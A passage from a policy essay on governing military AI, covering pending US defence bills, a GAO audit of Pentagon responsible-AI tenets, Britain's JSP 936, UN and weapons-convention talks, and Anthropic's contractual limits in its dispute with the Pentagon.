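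The committee took other language from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, including the idea of "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. In the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), this responsibility involves being able to supervise, intervene in or end the use of force, "when appropriate given system design". The designer of a weapon that nobody could recall might use that qualifier to argue that intervention was not appropriate for it.

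None of these provisions had become law by mid-November 2026. The committee reported its bill to the Senate on 15 June, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). A vote to begin debate failed on 14 July, with 50 in favour and 46 against, after Democrats objected to the war with Iran and the size of the budget. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The next day, the Senate's motion to take up the bill was withdrawn, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the policy bill and the defence spending bill at the same time, according to Defense Daily's November report *Kaine*. Negotiators could still drop or rewrite any of the provisions.

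### The audit of ten projects

The GAO's report of 14 October 2026 gives some idea of how well the Pentagon follows its existing guidance. A 2021 Pentagon memo set out six "responsible AI" tenets, which deal mainly with oversight, verification, monitoring and cooperation with allies. They apply to AI in general, not only to weapons. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and do not have the force of a department instruction.

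The GAO surveyed officials on ten projects out of more than 300. The ten included tools that identify targets, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions, so the survey reached some of the decision support that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. KJZZ gives these results:

| Answer | Officials out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in using the project in operations | 6 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets | 4 |
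| The official did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project once in use | 3 |

Most of the ten projects had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets, and some were at an early stage. The first row of the table may not be bad news, since a team that looks for risks should find some. The third row is more worrying, because the tenets encourage monitoring and because image-recognition software can fail when the weather changes.

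Ten projects are too few to describe 300. Even in a random sample, three answers out of ten would be compatible with a true share of about 7 to 65 percent, or roughly 20 to 195 projects. The GAO did not choose the ten at random, so they may differ from the rest in ways that statistical methods cannot correct. The answers also come from people describing their own work.

As of April, the Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 efforts in its plan for responsible AI, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). In February, the division in charge had filled three of its ten posts, or one person for every hundred projects. A working council meant to help the services solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department said they had problems during that time that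 more cooperation could have eased.

The GAO recommended a formal charter for the council and enough staff for the division. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October. Officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the empty posts during a reorganisation. Representative Don Bacon had raised a related problem at a hearing in May 2025, saying that the department had plenty of senior officials but "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

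### Britain's responsible officers

The main AI policy of Britain's Ministry of Defence, JSP 936 (2024), covers AI-enabled systems across the ministry, including those that are not weapons. In response to the policy, each of the ministry's organisations nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer. According to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the officer must make sure that the organisation has processes, policies and ways to escalate problems that show it has addressed the ministry's ethical principles. One of those principles calls for clear human responsibility and defined means of human control throughout a system's life.

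A British minister or auditor who has doubts about a planning tool knows which officer to ask. But each officer belongs to the organisation he or she checks, and must show that procedures exist. An organisation could have excellent procedures and still give a reviewer only 20 seconds per recommendation. The ministry can also change JSP 936 without a vote in Parliament, because it is an internal policy.

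### The United Nations, REAIM and the weapons convention

The main reason to seek international rules is that any state can relax its own if it fears that a rival has none. The broadest international texts so far are not binding, and the negotiations that could produce a binding text cover only weapons.

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of a system's life, and it asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. The resolution therefore covers intelligence and planning tools. But such resolutions are recommendations, and this one provides for no inspections or penalties.

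The REAIM summits on responsible military AI, started by the Netherlands and South Korea, have also dealt with military AI in general. About 60 states, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024. The blueprint calls for "appropriate" human involvement but, like Directive 3000.09, does not define "appropriate". Support had fallen by the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, where 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document. The United States and China did not sign.

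The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. It restricts particular weapons through separate protocols that bind only the states that accept them. At the review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries asked for formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any one of the three could have blocked the plan.

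Early on 21 November, the members agreed on a compromise. A group of government experts has two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the group has no clear mandate to negotiate one, which 163 states had called for in a General Assembly committee the month before. The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people directly, and to restrict the others.

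The compromise is more than the talks had produced in over ten years, but it does not commit any state to a limit. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of several formal meetings. Disagreements over procedure also prevented the conference from reviewing how states carry out the existing convention.

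### Anthropic, the Pentagon and suppliers' terms

A company that sells AI can also reserve decisions for people through its terms of use. These terms bind the customer by contract, and the company can enforce them by refusing service or by building limits into the model. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over two such terms, its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, following its January strategy, wanted permission to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. It declared the company a supply-chain risk for refusing, and Anthropic challenged that decision in court.

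The Pentagon's case was mainly about authority. Its officials said they did not intend to use AI for either disputed purpose, but that no company should dictate how the military makes operational decisions. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers. Commanders also need to know that a tool will not stop working during an operation because its maker reads the contract differently.

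In a public statement in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the government makes military decisions. He argued that the company's models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values even where the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible. Better models could remove his first objection but not his second, because more accurate surveillance would make that problem worse.

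The Pentagon is right that a supplier has no mandate to decide how a country defends itself. But a company that declines to sell something is not making that decision, as long as the government can buy elsewhere. The Pentagon's position is stronger once a model is part of Maven and hard to replace, because the supplier's refusal begins to work like a veto. Vague public rules strengthen Anthropic's position, since a promise to follow Directive 3000.09 does not reassure a company much if nobody has defined the directive's main phrase.

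Congress could settle who sets these two limits by setting them itself. The Coons-Reed bill would forbid autonomous weapons from using lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment", and would forbid AI surveillance of people in the United States without a warrant, except where other law allows it. Both rules would come from elected legislators, which answers the Pentagon's objection, but they are worded loosely enough that much of Anthropic's worry would remain.

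### Rules for weapons and rules for advice

Neither side in that dispute proposed keeping language models out of planning. Most rules that reserve decisions for people do not apply to planning, or apply to it only as guidance.

| Rule | Whom it binds | A weapon that picks its own targets | Software that recommends targets or plans | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon staff | Covered | Not covered | Senior Pentagon officials |
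| Responsible AI tenets | Pentagon staff, as guidance | Covered | Covered | The Pentagon, with outside audits by the GAO |
| Coons-Reed bill | The Pentagon, if it becomes law | Covered, with exemptions | Unclear | An under secretary and the test office |
| Defence act for 2026 | US intelligence agencies | Not its subject | Covered if an agency uses it | Heads of agencies |
| JSP 936 | British defence staff | Covered | Covered | An officer in each organisation |
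| UN resolution 79/239 | Nobody | Covered | Covered | Nobody |
| Future convention instrument | States that accept it, if it is binding | Covered | Not its subject | Undecided |
| Anthropic's two limits | Its customers | Forbidden if fully autonomous | Allowed | The company |

The Coons-Reed bill is unclear because its review applies to any "artificial intelligence capability", while its exemptions include "systems that are not weapon systems". A planning assistant fits both descriptions. If the exemption applies, the assistant would not have to undergo the review or the testing, but the ban on nuclear launch decisions would still cover it.

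The defence act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, goes further for one group of users. It requires the heads of intelligence agencies to track how well their AI performs, including its safety, fairness and lawfulness, and calls for testing standards for the publicly available models they use. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, welcomes this but calls the framework "threadbare" compared with guidance from the Biden administration, which provided for independent reviewers and protection for whistleblowers. The act deals more with how good the software is than with who decides. Another part requires a strategy for very advanced AI, with guardrails "to maintain appropriate human decision-making", according to the Institute for Law & AI. How much human control this requires again depends on how "appropriate" is interpreted.

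In the case of the false report about a nuclear cargo on a Chinese ship, none of the American rules in the table plainly required the analyst to label the report as machine-made, or the commanders to look at the original intelligence before they sent aircraft. Directive 3000.09 did not apply because nobody used an autonomous weapon. The act's duties fall on the heads of intelligence agencies, and the analyst worked in special operations. The Senate's repository might have recorded the episode as a near miss, and the House bill would set up a department-wide programme for reporting AI problems, but both would apply only after the event.

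Legislators may have started with weapons because a weapon is a distinct object that fires at a definite moment. A language model can write both a canteen menu and a blockade plan, and a senior review of everything it writes would be absurd, so a rule for advice has to depend on the use. Gillibrand's proposal in the U.S. Senate (2026) takes this approach by letting the secretary designate "high-consequence" uses of AI, including intelligence support for lethal targeting and decision support in time-sensitive operations. Officials in a hurry would have a reason to call their own use routine, so someone would have to check how they classified it, and the Pentagon division best suited to that job had three people in February.
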